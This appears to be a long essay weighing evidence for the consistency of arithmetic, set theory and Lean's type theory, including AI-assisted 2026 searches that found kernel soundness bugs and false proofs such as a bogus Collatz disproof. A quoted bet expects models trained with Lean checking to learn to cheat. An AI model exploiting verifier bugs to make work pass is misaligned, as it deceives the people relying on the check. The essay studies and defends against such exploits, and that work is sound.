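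Gentzen assumed that no computable sequence of these expressions can keep getting smaller forever. For example, a sequence that starts at ω + ω has to drop to something smaller, which could be ω plus a million. After at most a million more steps, it reaches ω or something below it. From ω it has to drop to an ordinary whole number, perhaps 10^100, and then only finitely many steps remain. The sequence has to end, although its starting point puts no limit on how long it can last.

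Chow, following the philosopher William Tait, presents Gentzen's consistency proof as a game. The board holds some sentences of arithmetic, and the player tries to reach a true equation between particular numbers. When the player points to a sentence that begins "there is an *x*", the player picks the number, but when it begins "for every *x*", an opponent picks it. The player chooses a half of each "or" sentence, and the opponent chooses a half of each "and" sentence. Gentzen showed how to turn any proof in PA into a winning strategy for the sentence it proves. Each position in the strategy has an ordinal below ε₀, which drops with every move, so the game has to end. The sentence 0 = 1 is false and allows no moves, so it has no winning strategy, and PA therefore doesn't prove it.

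Apart from the assumption about decreasing sequences, the argument needs only primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a weak theory without quantifiers such as "for every" and "there is". For any fixed limit on the height of the towers of exponents, PA can prove that the sequences end. If PA is consistent, it can't prove this for all heights at once, because it would then prove its own consistency, Con(PA).

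Voevodsky objected that the usual kinds of induction can't establish Gentzen's assumption. Chow replies that its proof is a normal inductive argument, and that nobody rejected a famous theorem about graphs whose proof used far stronger induction. That is a fair defence of the proof as mathematics, but people who accept normal mathematics already had the model argument. Gentzen's proof makes the most difference to someone who distrusts complicated formulas but finds it obvious that these sequences end. Alfred Tarski remarked that Gentzen's proof had made the consistency of arithmetic more evident to him by perhaps an epsilon, the usual symbol for a tiny quantity.

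Other consistency proofs rely on different assumptions. Gheorghiu's *Classical Arithmetic Without Bivalence* (2025) uses only ordinary induction to prove that PA is consistent, but it relies on a theory of meaning in which a "for all" sentence holds if it holds for every term in the language. Gheorghiu says the proof does not rest on a weaker or more secure basis than PA.

### Short proofs of bounded consistency

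A restricted version of the model argument for PA's consistency also works inside PA, using a definition of truth for formulas of limited size, as Artemov's procedure does. Pudlák showed that the length of the resulting proofs of Con_n(PA) need only grow polynomially in *n*. If the length were *n*^3, for example, a proof of a million symbols would rule out every proof of a contradiction of up to 100 symbols.

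Given Pudlák's result, someone who accepts each proof in PA on its merits but hesitates to say that all of PA's axioms are true can come to believe Con_n(PA) for quite large *n* without making a new assumption.

Such a proof can't reassure anyone who doubts PA. It also uses induction for more complicated properties than the proofs it covers do. So someone who trusts induction only for simple properties is reassured only about proofs that use it for even simpler ones.

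A sceptic might prefer a proof in a much weaker theory of Con_n(PA), the statement that PA has no proof of a contradiction of length n or less. Pudlák and others conjecture that the length of these proofs grows faster than any polynomial in n. Chow points out that if they are right, any proof a sceptic could read would exclude only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. The sceptic might then still think it worth searching for longer contradictions.

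### Sets built in stages

To use the model argument for ZFC, we need some idea of what its axioms describe. The usual answer is the iterative picture, in which sets appear in stages. The first stage contains only the empty set, and each later stage contains every set whose members all appeared earlier. The first five stages contain 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 sets. Infinite stages follow all the finite ones, and there is no last stage.

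In this picture a set always appears after its members, so no set belongs to itself. Since there is no last stage, no set contains all sets or all ordinals. This blocks Russell's and Burali-Forti's paradoxes. It also suggests that Frege's mistake was to let every condition determine a collection, no matter when the members appear.

Most of ZFC's axioms are easy to check against the picture of sets as formed in stages, but the axiom of replacement is harder. Roughly, the axiom is that if we replace each member of a set with some other set, the results also form a set. This requires a stage later than all those at which the replacements are formed, and the philosopher George Boolos argued in 1971 that the picture doesn't guarantee one. If there were only ω + ω stages, all the other axioms would hold but replacement would fail.

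The picture also came later than most of the axioms. Zermelo published his first list in 1908 but described the stages only in 1930, so the picture may fit the axioms partly because it was devised after them. Levy quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who thought most people believe ZF is consistent because they suppose they have a model in mind, "perhaps hazily conceived". A hazy model is some evidence of consistency, but Frege thought he had a clear idea of what his axioms described, and they turned out to be inconsistent.

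### One order of strength

Set theorists have proposed many further axioms about very large sets. One is that an inaccessible cardinal exists. The sets formed before the stage marked by such a cardinal satisfy all the axioms of ZFC, so ZFC with this axiom added proves Con(ZFC).

Logicians say that one theory is at least as strong as another if weak arithmetic proves that the consistency of the first implies the consistency of the second. They can construct pairs of theories where neither is at least as strong as the other, but nearly all the theories that mathematicians have proposed for other reasons can be ranked by strength in a single order.

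Theories about quite different subjects can be ranked on the same scale of consistency strength. In 1970 Robert Solovay used an inaccessible cardinal to build a model of ZF, with a weak form of the axiom of choice, in which every set of real numbers has a well-defined length. Saharon Shelah proved in 1984 that the inaccessible cardinal is necessary. So a theory about measuring sets of real numbers has exactly the same consistency strength as a theory about very large sets.

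Some set theorists count this order as evidence that the theories are consistent, since nobody would expect arbitrary axioms to fit together so neatly. This evidence seems weak to me, because a proof that compares two theories would be correct even if both were inconsistent. Reinhardt's axiom also looked like the natural endpoint of this order until Kunen refuted it.

Failed searches for contradictions in theories stronger than ZFC also test ZFC, because any contradiction in ZFC is also a contradiction in every theory built on it. Jack Silver tried to derive a contradiction from measurable cardinals, which are much larger than the first inaccessible ones, and instead developed a detailed theory of them. A determined attack by an expert may have done more than many years of routine use to raise the probability that a contradiction in ZFC would have been found if one existed.

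### Bourbaki's record and Woodin's prediction

Some mathematicians have been satisfied with the fact that long use has turned up no contradictions. Nicolas Bourbaki, the pseudonym of a group of mainly French mathematicians who rebuilt much of mathematics on set theory, wrote in 1949 that the absence of contradiction is an empirical fact. Bourbaki thought contradictions became less likely as a branch of mathematics developed. If one did appear, Bourbaki expected mathematicians to change the axioms, as they had been correcting their errors for 25 centuries.

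This is a sensible attitude for getting on with the work, but it assumes that people would come across a contradiction, if there were one, as mathematics developed. Harvey Friedman announced a result in 2015 that gives this assumption some support in the case of PA. By a standard theorem of analysis, any infinite sequence of fractions between two fixed bounds has a subsequence whose terms get arbitrarily close together. As Chow reports, Friedman showed that if PA is inconsistent, then this theorem together with some very weak axioms is inconsistent too. Everyone who uses the theorem is therefore working with principles that would be inconsistent if PA were, although a contradiction might be just as hard to find there.

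The set theorist W. Hugh Woodin proved that a theory about infinite games is exactly as strong as ZFC plus infinitely many Woodin cardinals. He then predicted that nobody will find a contradiction in either theory in the next 10,000 years. He regards this as a prediction about the physical universe, since a contradiction is something a person or a machine could write down.

A single discovery could refute this prediction, but the record so far gives it limited support. In the earlier model, contradictions have different rates of discovery, and half come to light within three years. If ZFC has a contradiction that has stayed hidden for 104 years, the chance that it stays hidden for another 10,000 is 107/10,107, or about 1%. On this model, predicting that nobody will find a contradiction in ZFC for 10,000 years is therefore almost the same as claiming that ZFC is consistent. Woodin can make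 this prediction because he also relies on the conviction that the picture of the universe of sets is meaningful.

### Levy's demand for proof or intuition

Levy thinks that the record of use gives no adequate ground for belief. He argues that we should withhold belief from every statement by default. We have no evidence about whether Cleopatra ate an even number of grapes, so we should have no belief either way. He says the same about Goldbach's conjecture for numbers below 10^(10^100), despite all the cases that computers have checked. In his view, only a proof, a reliable intuition or a combination of the two can justify belief.

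Levy holds that a claim of consistency, like any other mathematical claim, needs a proof or an intuition to support it. He applies this even to the claim that no contradiction can be derived from a theory in fewer than 10^(10^100) symbols. Gödel's second theorem makes consistency harder to prove, but Levy doesn't accept this as a reason to lower the standard.

PA rests on the intuition that the natural numbers are exactly what we can reach from 0 by repeatedly adding 1. Anyone who accepts this as clear can use the model argument. A similar intuition about arbitrary sequences supports second-order arithmetic, which also covers sets of numbers, and one about arbitrary functions supports third-order arithmetic, which adds sets of those sets.

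Levy insists that nobody can accept an intuition only partly. When mathematicians stopped trusting geometrical intuition, they stopped allowing it in proofs at all. So someone who thinks the idea of an arbitrary function is too unclear to settle every question about functions can't keep believing that third-order arithmetic is consistent merely because it has worked so far. Levy also reports that Silver doubted the consistency of third-order arithmetic, Reuben Goodstein that of PA, and Gentzen that of second-order arithmetic.

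Levy supports his rejection of the record with Hamkins's example, described earlier, of the negation of Fermat's Last Theorem. But most of the later mathematicians who tried to refute that negation expected it to be refutable. They had proved the theorem for one exponent after another, and by 1993 computers had helped to cover every exponent up to four million. Nothing comparable suggests that ZFC is inconsistent. So the example is a good reason to keep the detection probability *d* low, but not to start with a low credence in ZFC.

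### Belief and degrees of belief

In *Resurrecting Logical Probability* (2001), the philosopher James Franklin argues that a probability can measure how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and that this support is an objective relation between the two. He notes that mathematicians regularly weigh numerical evidence for conjectures without anyone concluding that mathematics isn't objective.

Franklin also uses the economist John Maynard Keynes's distinction between a probability and its weight, the amount of evidence behind it. We may give heads a probability of 1/2 only because a coin looks symmetrical, or because it has also landed heads in about 500 of 1,000 throws. New evidence should change the first probability much more easily. Similarly, someone could give a new theory and PA the same credence, but it would take much more evidence to change their mind about PA.

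Franklin's approach runs into the problem of logical omniscience. If a theory T is inconsistent, complete logical support for Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, would be 0 no matter how many searches had failed to find a contradiction. To count a failed search as evidence, Franklin would need something like Garber's restricted calculations.

Paseau doesn't commit to Franklin's view of probability, but he makes the stronger claim that evidence without proof can sometimes give us knowledge of a mathematical statement. He goes through the main accounts of knowledge, such as true belief from a reliable process or belief that could not easily have been false, and finds that each one either allows knowledge without proof or doesn't apply to mathematics. He gives primality tests as an example, because the results would have been different if the number tested had been composite.

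This argument is less convincing for ZFC. If the shortest contradiction were very long, mathematicians would have worked for the same century without finding it and would believe in consistency just as firmly. Their failure to find a contradiction is evidence of consistency only to the extent that they would probably have found one if it existed. The argument works better for Goldbach's conjecture. Alan Baker, whose objection to checking small numbers came up earlier, has since changed his mind. In *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024), he now thinks small numbers are typically the more severe test.

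Paseau also has an argument about how evidence accumulates. If each new successful case adds some support, and total support can never exceed 1, then support must approach a limit, and nearly all of it comes from some initial run of cases. The same reasoning applies to years of work in ZFC. If each year adds some support, then after some point all later years together add very little. The argument doesn't establish whether mathematicians have reached that point, or how high the limit is.

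Levy asks when we may believe something outright, whereas Franklin and Paseau also ask how confident we should be. Separating these questions resolves much of the dispute. A mathematician can give Con(ZFC) a credence of 0.99 and still decline to call it established, just as a lottery player can be almost certain of losing without knowing that they will lose.

Levy rejects the idea that ever larger collections of sets become gradually less credible, because he considers it a statistical way of thinking. But anyone who assigns degrees of belief has to think this way. Third-order arithmetic contains PA, so its consistency can't be more probable than PA's and may well be less probable. People who have to decide how much to rely on a theory need such comparisons, and Levy's rule allows only belief or doubt.

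### Nelson's attempt to refute arithmetic

In September 2011 Edward Nelson announced a proof that PA and a small part of PRA are inconsistent. In *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic*, Baez (2011) reported this and bet that the proof contained a mistake, but he took the attempt seriously because Nelson had done important work in mathematical physics.

Nelson's doubts were about induction. Repeated exponentiation quickly gives expressions for numbers that nobody could reach by repeatedly adding 1. We assume that the rules for calculating such an expression would eventually produce an ordinary number, but we can only say how many steps this takes by using expressions for numbers just as large. Nelson (2015), in *Inconsistency of Primitive Recursive Arithmetic*, calls this reasoning circular.

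His strategy used a theorem by Gregory Chaitin about the complexity of numbers. The complexity of a number is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Chaitin proved that for every consistent theory T of the usual kind, there is a limit ℓ such that T cannot prove that any particular number has complexity above ℓ. If it could, a program of fewer than ℓ bits could search the proofs in T for the first such result and print the number, contradicting that result.

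Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz turned Chaitin's theorem into a new proof of Gödel's second theorem. There are more numbers from 0 to 2^(ℓ+1) than programs of at most ℓ bits, so at least one of these numbers has complexity above ℓ. Suppose exactly one does. Running all the short programs until they have printed the other numbers would then give a proof in the theory T that the remaining number has complexity above ℓ. Chaitin's theorem rules out such a proof if T is consistent, so there must be at least two such numbers. If T could prove its own consistency, this reasoning could be carried out within T and repeated to exclude two, three and every larger count, leaving no possible count and so a contradiction.

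Nelson tried to get the same absurd result without assuming that the theory proves its own consistency. He worked in a weak theory that can prove the consistency of versions of itself whose proofs are limited in complexity. He hoped that each step of the argument would need only one of these restricted versions.

The mathematician Terence Tao objected that ℓ has to be larger than the program that searches the proofs. A program that searches only proofs within certain limits has to contain those limits. Nelson's argument uses more than 2^ℓ different limits, so some take more than ℓ bits to describe and make the program too long. A program without the limits would be short enough, but it might find a proof outside them. To get a contradiction from such a proof, Nelson would need the whole theory to prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent.

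Nelson at first disagreed, and Tao explained the problem in more detail. Daniel Tausk had found the same error independently. Nelson accepted the objection on 1 October, four days after Baez's post. He withdrew the claim in *inconsistency of P* (Nelson 2011) and added that the consistency of PA "remains an open problem".

The experts' confidence seems to have changed very little. Tao joked that physicists would confirm faster-than-light neutrinos before anyone repaired the proof. In an online discussion, *Edward Nelson claims proof of inconsistency in Peano Arithmetic*, one working mathematician put the probability of consistency at about 0.995 for PA and 0.99 for ZF, hardly different from before. The commenter thought that Nelson's failure counted slightly in favour of PA, but that his methods might give others a new way to attack ZFC.

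These small changes are reasonable. Suppose someone gives PA a 0.5% chance of being inconsistent. Suppose also that Nelson is equally likely to announce a mistaken refutation whether or not PA is consistent, and that if PA is inconsistent, he is just as likely to announce a correct one. His announcement then raises the probability of inconsistency from 0.5% to about 1%, and the discovery of the error brings it back down. If Nelson's whole project had a 5% chance of finding an existing contradiction, its failure raises the probability that PA is consistent from 99.5% to only 99.52%.

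A failed search like Nelson's is stronger evidence that Peano arithmetic is consistent than another few years of ordinary arithmetic, because he was looking for a contradiction and used ideas that few other people were trying. Baez remarked that if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent but everyone believed in it, finding the contradiction would take a long time, so mathematics needs a few people trying to prove it inconsistent.

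Nelson went back to work the day after he withdrew the claim, and by 2013 he thought he had repaired the proof. He died in 2014. Tao and the logician Sam Buss report in an afterword to Nelson's paper that the new version still seems to assume the consistency of the weak theory at the crucial step. They add that he planned to convince people by writing out an actual contradiction, line by line, and had built a program called *qea* to check every step.

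## The 2026 searches for contradictions in Lean and Rocq

Nelson never produced a contradiction for his program to check. In 2026 several people got proof assistants to accept proofs of contradictions, usually with help from AI. In Lean, each of these proofs depended on a mistake in the software, and none revealed a contradiction in the axioms.

Such mistakes matter more now that AI writes proofs too long for anyone to read. Thomas Hales led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, which took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. His paper *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) describes Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from September, for which AI wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. To know whether those lines are correct, readers have to rely on the kernel, the part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs.

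### Claude's search for a proof of False

Both Lean and Rocq have a proposition called False, which by definition should have no proof. It serves the same purpose as 0 = 1 in arithmetic.

Early in 2026 Tristan Stérin, who founded the collaboration that determined BB(5), had teams of Claude agents look for proofs of False. They found several in Rocq. They also found bugs in nanoda, Chris Bailey's independent checker for Lean proofs, but no proof of False that Lean's official kernel would accept. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, cited the failure to find one in March as part of Lean's track record.

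This failed search was more informative than most, because the same agents had found this sort of mistake in similar programs, Rocq and nanoda. It was still unclear how often they would find such a mistake, and any left in Lean's official kernel, which had far more users than nanoda, may have been harder to find.

Suppose the official kernel had a 50% chance of containing an exploitable soundness bug before the search, and the agents had a 2/3 chance of finding such a bug if it existed. (The 2/3 is only for illustration.) Out of 600 such kernels, 300 would have a bug, and the agents would find it in 200 of them. Of the 400 kernels where they found nothing, 100 would still have a bug. So the failed search lowers the chance of a bug from 50% to 25%.

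### Two bugs in July

Within five months, people had found two soundness bugs in the official kernel. Patrick Hulin found the first, issue #14484, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean (2026) release note of 22 July. Exploiting it would require a malicious metaprogram (a program that runs while Lean is putting a proof together) running in the same process as the kernel. Such a metaprogram already had cruder ways of getting a bad proof accepted.

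Lean's developers therefore advise people who distrust a proof's source to check the proof with a tool called Comparator. The tool runs the submitted code in a sandbox, exports the finished proof as plain data, compares the theorem's statement with a trusted copy and has a kernel check the result. The first bug did not affect Comparator.

The second bug, issue #14576, allowed a proof of False. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

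*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the fault to how the kernel handles nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its members, as 0 and "add one" build the natural numbers. It is nested if its definition places its own members inside another structure, as when a tree stores its branches in a list. The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler form, and in some cases it dropped part of the definition before checking it.

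Kumar's proof also passed a version of nanoda that was about a week old. That version did not have the official kernel's bug, but it had an unrelated one, which Jeremy Chen had reported and Bailey had fixed shortly before. The proof passed both checkers because it used both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that strong models had become available to everyone at about the same time.

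Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the kernel, and de Moura published a second postmortem, about the wider search, on 24 August. The Lean (2026) notes for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list 12 changes to the kernel. Five, including the fixes for both July bugs, repaired soundness bugs, and a sixth repaired a possible one. The other six tightened the kernel's checks or fixed problems that nobody knew how to turn into a proof of False. Two of the five soundness bugs could let a false theorem pass Comparator if Comparator used only the official kernel.

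Lean (2026) later reported in the notes for version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, that AI adversarial testing had found three more soundness issues.

Some mistakes were outside the kernel, so even a perfect search of the kernel's code would have missed them. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a tiny, mathematically meaningless file that Lean marked as a correct proof of the theorem. The fault was in a function that cuts pieces out of text, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The security company came across it while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6.

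### What the March failure was worth

The July bugs are evidence of how thorough Stérin's experiment was only if they existed when it ran. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as affected by the Collatz bug. Advisories sometimes use such a range when nobody has traced where a bug began, but there is other evidence that this one is old. Mario Carneiro's checker lean4lean has the same bug because he ported that part of the official kernel, and lean4lean could already check Lean's main library, Mathlib, in 2024. So the Collatz bug was almost certainly in the kernel in March, when the agents' failure to find a bug became part of Lean's track record. The release note for #14484 does not give a starting date for that bug.

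The calculation that gave 25% was not necessarily wrong. Events with that probability happen a quarter of the time, and the failed search did lower the chance of a bug given what people knew then. But the estimate of 2/3 for the detection probability should change.

Suppose the detection probability of 2/3 was an average over two possibilities. With probability 2/3 the agents were good searchers, who would find an existing bug 90% of the time, and with probability 1/3 they were poor ones, who would find it 20% of the time. Learning that the agents missed a bug raises the probability that they were poor searchers from 1/3 to 4/5, and lowers the average detection probability from 2/3 to 0.34. If the same agents then failed to find a bug in another kernel with even odds of having one, the probability of a bug would fall only from 50% to about 40%.

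The case for a lower estimate is stronger if the agents missed several bugs. If all five soundness bugs on the August list already existed in March, and the agents had an independent 2/3 chance of finding each, the chance of missing all five would be only 1 in 243. But the independence assumption is doubtful, since agents that don't think to examine part of the code will miss every bug in it. Some of the five could also have been outside their search, such as bugs that matter only when a malicious metaprogram shares a process with the kernel.

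A more powerful searcher can also make an earlier failed search redundant. Suppose again that the March agents would find 2/3 of such bugs, and that a newer model would find 5/6, including all those the March agents would find. If the newer model also fails, the chance of a bug falls from 25% to 1/7. It would be 1/7 even if nobody had run the March search, because the newer search covers everything the earlier one did. Two years of failed searches by improving models may therefore provide little more evidence than the last search alone.

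The March result was better evidence for the narrower claim that an agent trying to prove a theorem in March was unlikely to find a way past the kernel, since teams of similar Claude agents had deliberately looked for one and failed. That was much less reassuring once stronger models could write proofs, because the chance that somebody uses a kernel bug depends on who is submitting proofs. A mathematical theory doesn't have this problem in the same form, since a contradiction in ZFC would be there whoever looked for it.

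Finding and fixing a bug removes one mistake but also suggests that there were more than people had thought, so it can raise or lower confidence. If two good searchers working separately find the same bug, there are probably few others that they could find. Hulin and Kumar found different bugs within about a week, and OpenAI's search then found more, so it was reasonable in August to expect that some remained. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes the rise in discoveries as a short spike. The drop after the spike is encouraging only if people kept searching as hard as before.

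### Whether independent checkers catch errors

In June, slides from Lean (2026) had promoted independent kernels on the grounds that disagreements between them expose bugs that no single kernel would catch. Independent kernels are possible because Lean stores a complete record of each proof, called a proof object, that other programs can check.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, criticized this idea five days after Kumar published the Collatz file. Robin Milner had shown in the 1970s how to do without proof objects. In his design, only a small set of functions can create something of the type "theorem", so anything with that type must have come from the permitted rules of inference, and the program doesn't need to store the proof. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness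 error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Nanoda had not helped in the Collatz case. Paulson compared using proof objects to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either.

Two days later de Moura drew the opposite lesson from the same case. He thought checking with a second kernel still worked, because the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs, and an up-to-date nanoda rejected it. He also had new evidence, since nanoda caught all of the further mistakes that Selsam's search had found in the official kernel.

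These catches only partly answer Paulson. They show that nanoda can reject a proof that the official kernel wrongly accepts, but people already knew about each bug when they tried it on nanoda. Paulson was asking whether routine rechecking had ever revealed an unknown error. His own observation is also a failed search, and probably one with a low detection probability. According to Breitner, people had found very few soundness bugs in Lean before 2026. If almost nobody submitted proofs that exploited a bug, independent checkers had almost no bad proofs to catch.

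Later in August the evidence became more mixed. Lean fixed a bug in how the kernel decides whether something is a proposition, and nanoda had accepted the false proof that exploited it. The developers believe lean4lean does not have this bug. However, lean4lean had copied the Collatz bug, which the current nanoda did not have. Someone using up-to-date versions of all three checkers would have been safe from both bugs, but adding just one checker to Lean's kernel would not have been enough.

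A second kernel helps more against accidental errors than against deliberate attacks. Suppose an honest proof has a one in a million chance of running into a bug in the official kernel, and the same chance with nanoda. If the bugs are unrelated, the chance of it getting past both by accident is about one in a trillion. But an attacker can build one proof that uses a different bug in each kernel, as Kumar's did, so the attack only requires that each kernel still has some bug. If the probability of that is 30% for each kernel, and the two are independent, the attacker can fool both with a probability of 9%.

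So far this kind of attack has come from people, who wanted to demonstrate bugs. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to. Kumar also had a commercial reason to publish the Collatz file. His company uses Candle, which he helped to write. Candle is a version of the proof assistant HOL Light with its own correctness proof.

Paulson's other argument, which does not depend on whether second checkers work, is that people can derive inductive types and recursive functions from a few basic axioms in set theory or in the simpler logic of HOL Light. These derivations happen outside the kernel, so a mistake in them can't produce a false theorem. Lean builds such features into its kernel, and its second July bug was in one of them. Paulson names HOL Light and HOL4 as the best choices for people who care most about soundness. He concedes that Isabelle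 has had soundness bugs too, and that somebody might find a terrible one tomorrow.

Another defence is to inspect suspicious proofs directly. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two specialists who sign as Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether this will be enough. Max wins if, within a year, a flawed AI-generated Lean proof passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it publicly, and at least 48 hours pass before anyone finds that it is flawed. Max expects that models trained by having Lean check their proofs will learn to cheat, and has found in cybersecurity that nobody can guarantee security.

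Thomas, who writes metaprograms for Lean, also expects more soundness bugs and more attempts to exploit them, but thinks that experts will notice. For example, anyone who read the Collatz file, including Claude, could see the cheat. When someone writes out the file's faulty definition as ordinary source code, Lean rejects the definition before it reaches the kernel. Other tests may still show something strange about a trick that gets past the kernel, and Lean's programmers can easily invent new tests. Thomas worries more about an exploit hidden in a very large proof, since a model can easily write 100 million lines.

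### Kernels with a proof of their own

Breitner thought that more checkers would not be a real solution unless some came with a proof that they never accept a false statement. As a more modest first attempt, he asked Claude on 30 July to modify nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in a simple system of set theory. A mistake in the checker would then show up as a step it couldn't justify. This worked for a good part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made the checker too slow, and he gave up the attempt after a few weeks.

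The attempt did produce a useful tool. It rebuilds any inductive type in Lean from five very simple ones and proves that the rebuilt type follows the right rules. This is close to the method Paulson recommends, applied to Lean from the outside.

By October Breitner had a fully verified kernel, called con-leche. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that Claude wrote both the program and its consistency proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and proofs con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. The model interprets False as an empty set, so nothing con-leche accepts can contain a proof of False. A programming mistake that let con-leche accept a false theorem would contradict this result. The program is also fast enough for everyday use, and checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

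Lean 4.35.0 came with four additional kernels: con-leche, nanoda, lean4lean and con-ron. A single command exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox. With the "paranoid" option, the four additional kernels also check it, as does a copy of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted.

Even if con-leche's algorithm is correct, a fault in the compiler or supporting software could make the running program behave differently. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche from Lean into Rust, producing con-ron, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. The two programs rely on different compilers and supporting software, so the same fault is unlikely to affect both.

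Some circularity remains, because the official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, and bugs in that kernel made people want con-leche. If the kernel wrongly accepted the proof, the proof would give no assurance about con-leche.

This is less serious than it sounds. Triggering the July bugs required definitions deliberately built in an unusual way, so an honest proof would be unlikely to trigger one by accident. If Claude had exploited a bug on purpose, Breitner or someone else might notice, and other kernels can check the same proof. An attacker can adapt each new false theorem to whatever bugs the kernels still have, but con-leche's consistency proof changes only when con-leche does. People can keep examining the proof with better tools, and anyone who finds a bug in the official kernel can test whether the proof used it.

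Having con-leche check its own consistency proof would add less confidence. If con-leche has a bug, it might accept a faulty proof that it has no bugs, much as an inconsistent theory proves its own consistency.

The other assumption is that the set theory in which con-leche builds its models is consistent. Better programming can't remove this assumption. Con-leche is supposed to accept the correct proofs that people write in Lean, including those that use Lean's full theory. If Lean could prove without further assumptions that such a checker never accepts a proof of False, it would in effect prove its own theory consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, it can do that only if the theory is inconsistent.

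When Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, the new kernel, con-leche, was one of the checkers that the Lean community used on it. A few days earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had warned against assuming either that a paper with Lean code must be correct or that the soundness bugs have made Lean's approval worthless. OpenAI had prompted the warning by releasing 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena recommends several tests for AI-generated code, partly because even a perfect kernel can't check whether a theorem has been stated as its readers understand it. In many cases, nobody had yet carried out these tests systematically.

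### How strong Lean's theory is

The new kernels address possible errors in the program. Whether the theory it implements is consistent is a separate question, which logicians have answered by comparing the theory with set theory.

Everything in Lean has a type, and a proposition is a type whose members are its proofs. Types belong to larger types, called universes. Lean numbers the universes, and each belongs only to a later one. This avoids a type of all types, which made Martin-Löf's first theory inconsistent.

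In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to translate in both directions between set theory and the family of type theories that Lean and Rocq use. In the type theory, a set becomes a tree, which consists of a type A and a smaller tree for each member of A. Two trees represent the same set if every branch of each matches a branch of the other, and the members of a set are the trees that match its branches. With enough universes, the trees satisfy all the axioms of ZFC and contain inaccessible cardinals. Hales thinks this should somewhat reassure mathematicians who are used to sets.

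Carneiro later worked out the opposite translation, for Lean's version of the theory. Each type becomes a set, and each universe above the propositions becomes a collection of sets large enough to serve as a model of set theory, which is why the inaccessible cardinals are needed. Together, the two translations would turn any contradiction in Lean's theory into one in ZFC plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, and vice versa, so the two theories are equiconsistent.

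Here "infinitely many" has to mean a separate axiom for each number *n*, that at least *n* inaccessible cardinals exist. Each Lean proof uses only finitely many universes, so translating it takes only finitely many of these axioms. A single axiom that infinitely many inaccessible cardinals exist would give a stronger theory. That theory could prove that Lean's theory is consistent, which Lean's theory cannot prove about itself if it is consistent.

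Equiconsistency alone isn't enough to make Lean's theorems trustworthy. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) point out that ZFC is equiconsistent with ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", but nobody would be persuaded by a theorem that depended on that axiom. They prove a closer connection between Lean and set theory, which covers every sentence of second-order arithmetic, the language for talking about numbers and sets of numbers. When such a sentence is translated into both in the usual way, Lean's theory proves it exactly if ZFC with the inaccessible cardinals does.

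Their example is a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture. The conjecture is a Π2 sentence, so it could be false even if a consistent theory proved it. But a mathematician who accepts the theorems of ZFC with inaccessible cardinals can also accept the Lean proof, because that theory proves the conjecture too.

Part of the strength comes from the axiom of choice, which Lean includes. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) shows that a type theory of this kind without choice can still prove that ZF is consistent, if it has the rule that every proposition is either true or false. It is still unknown whether this theory is as strong as the version with choice.

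If a kernel with no bugs accepted a proof of False, the result would be a contradiction in ZFC with some finite number of inaccessible cardinals, though not necessarily in ZFC itself. Comparing kernels wouldn't reveal the problem, because every correct kernel would accept the same proof. Con-leche makes such a discovery easier to interpret, because if it accepted a proof of False, and both its consistency proof and the software that runs it were sound, the fault would have to lie in the set theory.

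The 2026 searches provide little evidence about whether Lean's theory itself contains a contradiction. Agents that look for missing checks in a program are good at finding programming mistakes, but the axioms could be contradictory even if the code had no errors. The large amount of mathematics that people and AI have written in Lean is more relevant evidence. Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems, and nobody has reported a contradiction that follows from correctly applying Lean's rules. But most of those theorems are ordinary mathematics that ZFC can prove, so they would rarely test the part of Lean's theory that goes beyond ZFC.

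## Verifiers used on AI systems

A mathematician may want to know whether Lean's axioms are consistent, meaning that no proof from them, however long, leads to a contradiction. People who use a verifier to check AI-written code or a neural network usually need to know only that every input passes some test, which a computer can run on any single input.

### How much consistency a user needs

A consistent theory T with basic arithmetic proves no false Π1 sentence, because T could also prove the counterexample by calculation, which would give a contradiction. Suppose T proves "every *x* passes the test" in *n* symbols, but some input *k* fails, and T needs *c* symbols to prove the failure by calculation. T can also derive "*k* passes" from the general claim in slightly more than *n* symbols, so it has a contradiction of about *n* + *c* symbols. If T has no contradiction that short, *k* passes,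 even if T has longer contradictions.

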